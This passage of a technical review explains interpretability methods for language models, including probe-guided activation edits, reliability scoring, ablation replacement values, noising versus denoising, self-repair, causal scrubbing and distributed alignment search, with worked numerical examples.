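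Both methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. An edited activation can be an adversarial example for the probe. Suppose a linear probe on a 768-dimensional activation has a weight vector of length 1, spread evenly over the coordinates. Moving each coordinate by 0.112 changes the probe's score by 0.112 × √768, or about 3.1. This raises its probability for "plural" from 5% to 54%, although no coordinate has moved far. The model's later layers may use other directions for grammatical number, and along those directions the small changes mostly cancel out. In that case, the probe classifies the activation as plural, but the model's behavior stays the same. A researcher who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical number.

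### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes scores for both kinds of failure, an incomplete edit and damage to other properties. The scores come from validation probes, which are separate from the probe that produced the edit. Each validation probe returns a probability for every value of a property. The paper compares two sets of probabilities using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

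Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property. For a counterfactual edit, it is

1 − TV(probabilities after the edit, certainty of the new value)

If the edit should produce a plural and the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the goal is an equal probability for each of the k possible values, and the formula becomes

1 − k/(k − 1) × TV(probabilities after the edit, equal probabilities)

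If a probe still gives one of two values a probability of 0.7 after erasure, that probability is 0.2 away from the 0.5 that complete erasure would produce. The largest possible difference is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

Selectivity measures how well the edit preserved a property that it should have left alone:

1 − TV(probabilities before, probabilities after) / m

where m is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. Suppose an edit to the subject's number changes the validation probe's probabilities for the nearest noun from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4). The total variation is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The furthest the probabilities could have moved is to (0, 1), at a distance of 0.8. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

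Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit with completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.75 has a reliability of 1.35/1.65, or about 0.82. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but near-zero completeness, so its reliability is near zero.

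The validation probes have to be separate because a gradient attack adjusts the activation until the attacked probe gives the desired answer. Scoring the edit with that probe would measure only whether the attack had converged. Canby and colleagues used 40% of their sentences to train the editing probes, another 40% to train the validation probes and the rest for testing. They also selected the validation data so that the subject's number and the nearest noun's number were independent. Otherwise, a validation probe for one might partly measure the other, as in Kumar and colleagues' proof. They left the correlation in the editing probes' data because researchers often can't remove it in practice.

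Training one probe to guide the edit and another to check it removes the most obvious circularity, but two probes trained on the same kind of activation can still share weaknesses. An adversarial change to the activation that targets one probe may also change the other's output.

### Erasure against rewriting in BERT

Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, using the task of filling in the verb in Wikipedia sentences from the LGD data set (Linzen, Goldberg and Dupoux). The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of a noun just before the verb. Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb form in 98.62% of cases. In the last layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%. The table gives each method's scores in that layer, at the strength where the method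 was most reliable.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | rewrites, linear | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | rewrites, nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | rewrites, nonlinear | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | rewrites, nonlinear | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

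(AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks. RLACE searches for a small subspace to remove by setting a projection and a probe against each other.)

Every rewriting method was more reliable than either erasure method. The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative, because both used the same probes and differed only in whether they reversed or deleted the probe directions. Among the rewriting methods, the gradient methods were most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers.

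Part of the gap between the two families may come from the scoring. "The boy with the keys" has a counterpart with a plural subject, but English has no version in which the subject has no number. The validation probes were trained only on natural activations, so there is little reason to expect them to give a neutral prediction on an erased one. Canby and colleagues offer this explanation themselves and consider it a fault in the idea of erasure. Using equal probabilities as the target also lowers the scores. About 70% of the subjects in the test set were singular, and if a probe predicted that proportion once the property was gone, completeness could not exceed about 0.60.

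Much of INLP's low score remains unexplained, and nonlinear information that survives the erasure probably accounts for some of it. The validation probes in the table were small nonlinear networks. When Canby and colleagues used linear probes instead, the completeness of INLP and RLACE rose, as expected if these methods remove only the information a linear probe can read.

They present their results as an answer to Kumar and colleagues, whose evidence covered removing properties but not counterfactual edits. The comparison supports rewriting over INLP and RLACE, but it left out LEACE and mean projection, the two methods that later did better in amnesic probing.

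Edits with higher reliability generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, mostly because they were more complete. At most strengths, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. The gradient methods did as much damage only at strengths where their selectivity had dropped further. These verb results come from edits to the last layer, just before BERT's output computation, so they provide little evidence about how earlier layers find the subject.

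### Using the model's own output instead of a probe

In May 2026, Khorasani and colleagues applied the same scores to newer kinds of model and proposed a method that needs no probe to build the edit. Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI) changes the activation so as to raise the logit of the desired word and lower that of the original one. To turn "is" into "are", it repeats the step

h ← h + α ∇ₕ (logit of "are" − logit of "is")

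In the last layer, as they define it, the logits are a linear function of the activation. The gradient is therefore a fixed vector d, the model's output weights for "are" minus those for "is". K steps of size α add Kαd to the activation, whatever the sentence. They used 30 steps with α = 1.

Without the term that lowers the original word's logit, completeness on the LGD sentences fell from 0.941 to 0.741 in the larger of the two models, while selectivity hardly changed. Raising only the logit of "are" can also raise the logit of "is", because the output weights of the two words may point in similar directions.

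The two models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, and Pythia-70M, a small research model. The table shows their results on the LGD sentences.

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
| | AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| | PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 |
| | FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
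| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| | FGSM | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| | PGD | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |
| | AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |

(A second table in the paper gives PGD a reliability of 0.469 on Pythia, but that row repeats the Llama figures.)

Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests built from pairs such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", which should be followed by "he" and "she". HDMI was the most reliable method on most of these tests, but FGSM did better on some with Llama. On a test of sentences with a missing subject, FGSM scored 0.958, AlterRep 0.684 and HDMI 0.635. On a test of subordinate clauses, FGSM led by 0.968 to 0.946.

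HDMI leads partly because the competing methods were weak. On some tasks with Pythia, the probes those methods relied on reached only about 70% accuracy, which made those methods' edits unstable until Khorasani and colleagues gave the probes more training data. Selectivity is also a weak test in parts of CausalGym. Edits were supposed to preserve the kind of preposition near the verb, and every method scored exactly 1 on several tests. Those tests may contain too little variation in prepositions for an edit to disturb.

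HDMI also makes it hard to learn how the model works, because it changes the activation until the words the researcher chose become more likely. Adding 30d to the last layer raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 30 times the squared length of d, whether or not the model represents the subject as plural. The new verb is therefore evidence that the edit can control the output, but not that the model naturally uses the same mechanism.

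### Why a reliable edit may still be unnatural

Completeness and selectivity depend only on the validation probes' outputs. A linear probe for a two-valued property measures the activation along one direction. With two such probes, an edit could add a vector of any length perpendicular to both directions without changing either score. Nonlinear probes can be sensitive to more directions, but their training does not require their outputs to change when an activation becomes unusual.

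The earlier two-coordinate example shows that an edit can score well even when it moves an activation outside its natural range. Using AlterRep with the tilted probe and α = 1 to make the subject of "The keys near the cabinet" singular moves the activation from (2, −0.5) to (−0.8, −1.9). Suppose each validation probe correctly reads only its own coordinate and converts it to a probability of "plural" with σ(4x). The subject probe now gives "singular" a probability of 0.96. The probe for the nearest noun already gave "singular" the higher probability, and the edit raises it further, which leaves selectivity at 0.87. Reliability is 0.91. But the second coordinate is never below −0.5 in this example's natural activations, and the edit moves it to −1.9.

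Completeness rises as the validation probe becomes more certain, so an unnatural activation that lies far beyond every real plural may score higher than a typical plural. Choosing the edit's strength by reliability alone can therefore favour an edit that is too strong, unless selectivity also falls.

Canby and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of edit can produce activations that no input would produce. Their scores do not include the distance from natural activations, which has to be measured separately. Khorasani and colleagues encountered the problem when they extended HDMI to editing longer passages. Feeding the model weighted averages of word vectors took it off-manifold and quickly made its text less fluent, even when its activations were not edited, so they kept the averages out of the generation step. They evaluated HDMI's own edits only with validation probes.

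## Choosing the replacement value when patching or ablating

Patching and ablation don't need a probe. The researcher replaces the whole output of a component, such as an attention head, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that affect the outcome and that studies often leave implicit: the replacement value, the output measure and the reference set of inputs.

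Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. Researchers who want to know how much a component matters need the effect of deletion, but the measured drop in performance usually includes the effects of both.

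### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to measure how the model performs when the component contributes nothing. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set, which measures how the model performs when the output stays at its typical value but no longer varies with the input.

Suppose a unit has the value a = 5 on half of all sentences and a = 7 on the other half, regardless of the subject's number. A later neuron computes

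ReLU(a + 3s − 2)

where s is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The logit difference between "are" and "is" is the neuron's output minus 4.

| Value of the unit | Logit difference, plural subject | Logit difference, singular subject | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 7 (natural) | +2 or +4 | −4 or −2 | 100% |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −3 | −4 | 50% |
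| 6 (mean ablation) | +3 | −3 | 100% |

The unit looks essential for agreement under zero ablation but irrelevant under mean ablation. It carries no information about grammatical number, so mean ablation is right if the question is where the model stores that information. But the later neuron needs an offset of about 6, which only zero ablation reveals.

Every component in a transformer reads from the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components off-distribution. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zero ablation is likely to be too aggressive for this reason. In its experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

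The mean can also be an unnatural value, as with the unit above, which has a mean of 6 but never takes that value. This does no harm here because the later neuron responds smoothly, but a neuron that fired only for values between 5.5 and 6.5 would be inactive on every natural input and active on every ablated one. Mean ablation could then make performance worse or better, depending on what that neuron output.

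The output measure can also hide differences. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy cannot register damage below a floor and can miss small changes near its ceiling. In the table, for example, mean ablation changes every logit difference by 1, but accuracy stays at 100%. The paper also notes that an edit at the wrong point in the computation can remove a different quantity than the researcher intended.

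### Gaussian noise

Adding random noise to an activation tests how well the model copes when a signal is degraded. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 for causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts. They took prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the usual standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restored clean activations at one site at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" returned.

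Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues against adding noise to activations because it takes the model off-distribution and may have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise. The component then looks unimportant because the noise left its information intact.

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and compared noise with a single constant, which they fitted to do as little damage as possible. The unedited model gave the correct answer a probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant contains no information about the subject, so the higher probability with noise suggests that noise left some information about the subject's identity intact.

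Noise also separated the layers less clearly than the constant did. When Li and Janson restored five neighbouring attention layers at the last position, the best window recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Nobody knows the true locations, so neither set of results can be checked for accuracy.

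### A value from another input

Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. Redwood Research prefers it because it matches what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant. They mean that the model may depend on the component's outputs having their usual distribution, but not on which output belongs to which input. In the example above, resampling exchanges 5s and 7s, and every verb stays correct.

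Each activation copied in by resampling is natural by itself, but its combination with the rest of the run may not be, just as combining coordinates from different natural activations can produce a point off the data manifold. Resampling can also add wrong information where another replacement value would only remove information. For example, if a resampled head encodes "singular" in a sentence about keys, the verb may become singular, even though other components would have produced the plural if the head had carried no number information. This makes the head look more important than it is.

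Counterfactual ablation reduces such conflicts by copying from a matched input, as in the earlier patch between the "key" and "keys" sentences. It tests only the information that differs between the two inputs, so a head that tracks the word "cabinet", which is in both sentences, would seem to do nothing. The method also needs good pairs, which Li and Janson consider difficult or impossible to find for some behaviours.

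### An optimised constant

Optimal ablation asks how well the model could perform without the information in a component. It replaces the component's output with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) its output with the component set to a, L a loss that measures the difference, and E the average over inputs. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

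No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than optimal ablation. Every such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss can't be lower than the loss of its best constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information as optimal ablation, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured this additional damage in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by ablating every attention head and MLP layer in several ways.

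| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Random input | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

So for a typical component, most of the damage under zero, mean or resample ablation came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

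Optimal ablation could make an incomplete circuit look complete. To test a circuit, the set of components thought to perform a task, a researcher replaces everything outside it and checks whether the task still works. At 1,000 connections, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had 88% lower loss than the best under resampling and 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation. But optimal ablation fits the replacement constants to make the remaining circuit perform well, and nothing in the definition keeps them near natural activations. The constants are the same for all prompts, so they can't supply the answer to an individual prompt, but they could switch on a hidden pathway that helps or make up for an offset the circuit is missing.

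Li and Janson's best evidence for optimal ablation comes from circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. For IOI, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the hand-built one under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-built one had 84–85% lower loss than it did. This supports optimal ablation if the hand-built circuits are roughly right.

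### Copying into a corrupted run and copying out of it

Patching between two inputs can go in either direction. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of the clean one. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts an activation from the clean one. If the behaviour returns, that activation is sufficient to restore it in this setting. Noising does the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour disappears, the activation it replaced was necessary.

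The two directions can disagree. Let h and r be the signals of two heads, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose either head is enough to produce the full output:

Y = 4h + 4r − 4hr

The clean output is 4 and the corrupted output is 0. Denoising either head restores the output to 4, but noising either head leaves it at 4 because the other head compensates. If the model needs both heads, so that Y = 4hr, denoising one head leaves the output at 0, and noising one head reduces it to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda described these cases in 2024 as OR and AND circuits.

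*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is patched with corrupted activations. According to the review, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

### Interactions with the rest of the model

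The disagreement between noising and denoising follows from a product term. Let h be the output of the patched component, r the signal that bypasses it, and

Y = αh + βr + γhr

Write h and r for the clean values and h′ and r′ for the corrupted ones. Noising changes h to h′ while the rest of the model has its clean value r. Denoising makes the opposite change while the rest has its corrupted value r′. The effects are

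noising effect = (h − h′)(α + γr)

denoising effect = (h − h′)(α + γr′)

and the difference between them is

interaction = γ(h − h′)(r − r′)

With α = 2, β = 1, γ = 3, clean values of 1 and corrupted values of 0, the clean output is 6. Denoising h gives an effect of 2. Noising h lowers the output from 6 to 1, an effect of 5, and 3 of those 5 points come from the interaction between h and r. Halving the difference between the clean and corrupted values of both h and r would cut the interaction to a quarter. If γ were 0, there would be no interaction, no matter how much the two prompts differed.

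*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the same relation holds for transformers, where the effect measured by noising one component equals the denoising effect plus an interaction. Every component has a bypass because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it. The general formula replaces γ with the average curvature of the later computation between the clean and corrupted states. The size of the interaction is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in the bypass, and the largest curvature. If the later computation is nearly affine over that region, the interaction is close to zero.

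Curvature also limits attribution patching, which saves compute by using a gradient to estimate the effect of a patch. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tried it on two models that control robots. The estimates closely tracked the effects of actual patching in one model but not in the other.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares how noising and denoising rank attention heads on five tasks. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used new names with no repetition. With new names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. In another test, gradually moving the patched activations of six heads from their clean to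 their corrupted values increased the interaction roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when only h changes.

Interactions were rare in transformers compiled from short programs. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was below 0.00001. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits, so a method may do well on them and still fail on a trained model.

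The paper's most detailed evidence comes from 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The numbers below are changes in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the correct name to the output | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
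| L8H6 | uses the repetition to suppress the wrong name | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L10H7 | lowers the correct name's score | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 is the layer-9 head from the earlier example, whose rank depended on how the indirect effect was defined. Restoring it in a corrupted run improves performance a lot, but removing it from a clean run reduces performance only slightly.

Ranking heads by their denoising effect avoids the interaction, but it fails as a remedy. The published circuit has 26 heads, and the top 26 in this ranking include only one of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. Ranking by noising effect places all nine in the top 26.

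Choosing more similar prompts also shrinks the interaction. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly agree, but all four induction heads, including L5H5, drop out of the top 26. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so the comparison can't reveal the heads that detect repetition.

The effect of patching a group of components includes interactions between them. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. In a different task, ablating one MLP layer lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two.

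*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* recommends reporting the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. A large value indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components, but does not identify which components. In the IOI study, the head roles were already known from earlier group ablations, but researchers lack this information for most behaviours.

### Self-repair

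A noising experiment can miss an important component because later parts of the model compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the logit difference. When the researcher ablates it, two later heads increase their contributions by a total of 2 points, so the logit difference falls by only 1. If she keeps only heads with an effect above 1.5, she discards this one, a false negative.

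*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could therefore lead it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, called self-repair, for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. It found self-repair in many heads of the later layers, and also in other model sizes and families. The repair was only partial, so ablation usually still had some effect.

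Part of the apparent backup after an ablation comes from later heads suppressing the correct answer less. On the IOI task, L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three main heads that copy this name to the output and measured the change in every later head's contribution. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair, because they had less to suppress once the copying heads were gone. Other heads did act as backups, by a different mechanism.

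*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also reports that a head's interaction with the model as a whole does not reliably identify it as a backup. Three heads that earlier work had classed as backups had about the same effect whether or not the three copying heads were present. L10H2 had a small overall interaction, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the copying heads were ablated. Finding such a head requires ablating the right group first, and even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples.

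Self-repair therefore weakens any negative result from removing a part. If the verb doesn't change when the head is removed, the model may not use the head, or it may use the head but have a substitute. The researcher can measure the head's direct contribution by clamping all later components to their original values, which stops them from compensating. But then the head is missing while its backups behave as if it were present, a state that natural inputs may never produce.

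Clamping can also mislead a researcher who uses it to trace a path. If she holds a later component fixed and the effect of an edit survives, the effect may normally pass through that component and have taken another route only because she blocked it. A backup that becomes active this way shows what the model can do after damage, but it is weak evidence that the backup is part of the model's natural mechanism.

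### Causal scrubbing

Testing components one at a time misses their interactions. Causal scrubbing tests a complete hypothesis by making many replacements in the same run. The hypothesis consists of a diagram of the model's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed explanation, and a mapping from each step of the explanation to a part of the model.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one head outputs the subject's number and the model chooses the verb from this output alone. The reference sentence is "The keys near the cabinet". If the hypothesis is correct, the head's output on any other sentence with a plural subject should work equally well, so the researcher takes it from a sentence such as "The dogs by the door". She replaces the activations that should be irrelevant with those from a random sentence. The algorithm then does the same for the head's inputs, and so on back to the tokens.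 The model should still predict "are" if the hypothesis is correct.

The usual score is the share of performance that survives. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model has the same average loss as the original, and 0% means it does no better than if someone had shuffled the correct answers. Redwood Research scored three versions of an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two versions, each detailing only part of the mechanism, scored 88% and 84%. The version that combined all the details scored 72%.

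The method also showed that the standard account of induction heads is incomplete. In that account, the heads continue repeated sequences by predicting B after A if "A B" occurred earlier. This account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by revising the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens and use information from additional paths.

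Mean ablation is a less demanding test of a circuit than causal scrubbing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation and acknowledges that they are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standard. In early tests, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation test.

A wrong hypothesis can still score well, because scrubbing cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. For example, the nearest-noun rule would pass on sentences whose two nouns are both singular or both plural.

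A hypothesis can also score higher because it omits components. An explanation of IOI might omit heads such as L10H7, which lower the correct name's logit. Scrubbing then replaces their outputs with ones from random prompts, where they suppress other names. This raises the correct name's logit, which can hide the fact that the explanation wrongly omits other components.

Resampling can also remove noise that hurts the real model. Suppose two error terms are always equal, and each is +1 or −1. Their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If the hypothesis treats them as independent, scrubbing samples them separately and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed model may then perform better than the real one because the hypothesis omits a correlation.

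Finally, an average can hide changes that cancel out. If the original model has losses of 1 and 3 on two inputs and the scrubbed model has losses of 3 and 1, the score is 100% even though the behaviour changed on both. Comparing the two models' outputs on each input would reveal this.

The result of scrubbing also depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* uses sorting algorithms as an example. Quicksort and mergesort give the same output, so a hypothesis that describes only the output does not distinguish them. If the hypothesis specifies quicksort's intermediate steps but the model uses mergesort, scrubbing should damage performance.

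Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. This could expose a missing inhibitory head, but only if the adversary finds the right detail, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later wrote that few researchers had adopted it, partly because it made their explanations look bad, and that he thought the explanations were in fact bad.

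## Searching for a subspace that carries a variable

Replacing a component's whole output changes everything the component encodes. The residual stream at "keys" encodes the word's meaning as well as its grammatical number, so changing only the number requires finding the part of the activation that encodes it. That part may be a direction across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for that part by gradient descent.

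DAS selects the edit that best produces the predicted output, and the researcher then counts that output as evidence. The search can therefore return a direction that controls the answer even though the model does not use it to carry the variable. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether this happens in practice and whether to call it an illusion.

### Distributed alignment search step by step

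The researcher first writes down a causal model. For subject-verb agreement, the model could have one intermediate variable, the subject's number, and output "are" if it is plural and "is" if it is singular.

She then collects pairs of inputs. In one pair, the base is "The key near the cabinets" and the source is "The keys near the cabinet". The causal model takes the subject's number from the source and predicts "are". A model that followed the nearest noun would take the number from "cabinet" and predict "is", so this pair distinguishes the two explanations. She also includes pairs whose subjects have the same number, where the verb should not change.

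The search itself learns a rotation of the activation. An orthogonal matrix R turns the base and source activations into new coordinates. DAS copies the first k of these coordinates from the source to the base, leaves the others alone and rotates the result back. If k is 1, this amounts to

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

where v is the first row of R, a vector of length 1. The edited activation matches the source along v and the base in every perpendicular direction.

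The network continues its run from h′, and a cross-entropy loss compares its output with the causal model's answer. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, while the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then computes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the edited network gives the predicted answer. A single direction in a 768-dimensional activation has 767 adjustable numbers, so she should compute IIA on held-out pairs.

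A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation is needed. It has two hidden units and outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20°, so each hidden unit mixes the two. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the first input is taken from the source, the causal model predicts "true". But copying the first hidden unit from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), and the sum of 1.54 is below the network's threshold of 1.8. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate, and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is then 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

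In larger tests, DAS found alignments that a search over groups of neurons missed. One network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for a causal model that computes separately whether each pair is equal. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the one DAS learned reached 73%. A rival causal model that stores the identity of the first object stayed near the 50% expected by chance.

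A perfect score did not settle what the subspace encoded. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace of layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word entails the second", again with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation then split that subspace into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was apparently storing which words it had seen, and the relation between them could be computed from that. (These scores come from the training pairs, so they may be somewhat too high.)

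Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. They read this as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. The results in large networks suggest otherwise, because DAS found ways to control networks that had learned nothing when it had enough dimensions to search.

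### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a direction can arise. A patch along v changes the output only if the base and source differ along v and later computation responds to changes along v. A direction that carries the variable meets both conditions. But v can also meet both by combining a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on later computation, with a dormant direction, which affects later computation but hardly varies on natural inputs.

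In a two-dimensional example, the base activation is (1, 0), the source activation is (−1, 0), and the output equals the second coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. The base has a projection of 1/√2 on the unit vector v = (1, 1)/√2, and the source has a projection of −1/√2. Patching along v therefore adds −√2v = (−1, −1) to the base, which gives an edited activation of (0, −1).

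| What the researcher copies from the source | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The projection on v | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the patch along v changes the output, and it does so by giving the second coordinate a value that no natural input produces. The two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, but the patch changes the second by half that difference.

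Testing on new pairs does not expose the problem. With a base of (2, 0) and a source of (−3, 0), the same patch gives (−0.5, −2.5), and the output again moves toward the source. The direction generalises perfectly because it depends only on how the layer is built.

If v is (cos α, sin α), the patch changes the second coordinate by −2 cos α sin α. This change is largest in size at 45°, where v weights both coordinates equally, so an optimiser that maximises the effect will tend toward an even mixture.

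So far the network has no task, since its output is always 0 without patching. Makelov and colleagues add a third unit that also holds the input. An input x now produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. With a base of 1 and a source of −1, patching the third unit gives an output of −1, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation (0, −1, 1), and the output is again −2 + 1 = −1. The third unit still holds the base value of 1, but the second unit now adds −2 to the output. The direction would have an IIA of 100% on every set of pairs.

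The MLP layers of a transformer are a likely place for this. In GPT-2 small, each one computes 3,072 neuron activations and multiplies them by a matrix, W_out, to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space lie in the null space of W_out and can't affect the output. If an earlier component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, an MLP layer between them receives the signal too, and its neurons will usually vary with the signal along some null-space direction. Some other direction will write to where the later component reads the signal, because W_out can produce any vector in the residual stream. A search can combine these two directions even if the MLP layer plays no part in the task.

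Makelov and colleagues propose two checks that both split v into a disconnected part, which lies in the null space of W_out, and a connected part, which is the rest of v.

- The researcher patches along the connected part alone. If v carries the variable, most of the effect should remain. If the connected part is dormant, the effect should nearly vanish.
- She projects natural activations onto each part and compares the spread. In an illusory direction, the disconnected part separates the two classes of input well and the connected part separates them poorly.

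In the two-dimensional example, the connected part is the second coordinate. Patching it does nothing, and natural activations do not vary along it, so v fails both checks.

### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The layer 8 MLP is between these two groups, but the earlier work found no significant role for it.

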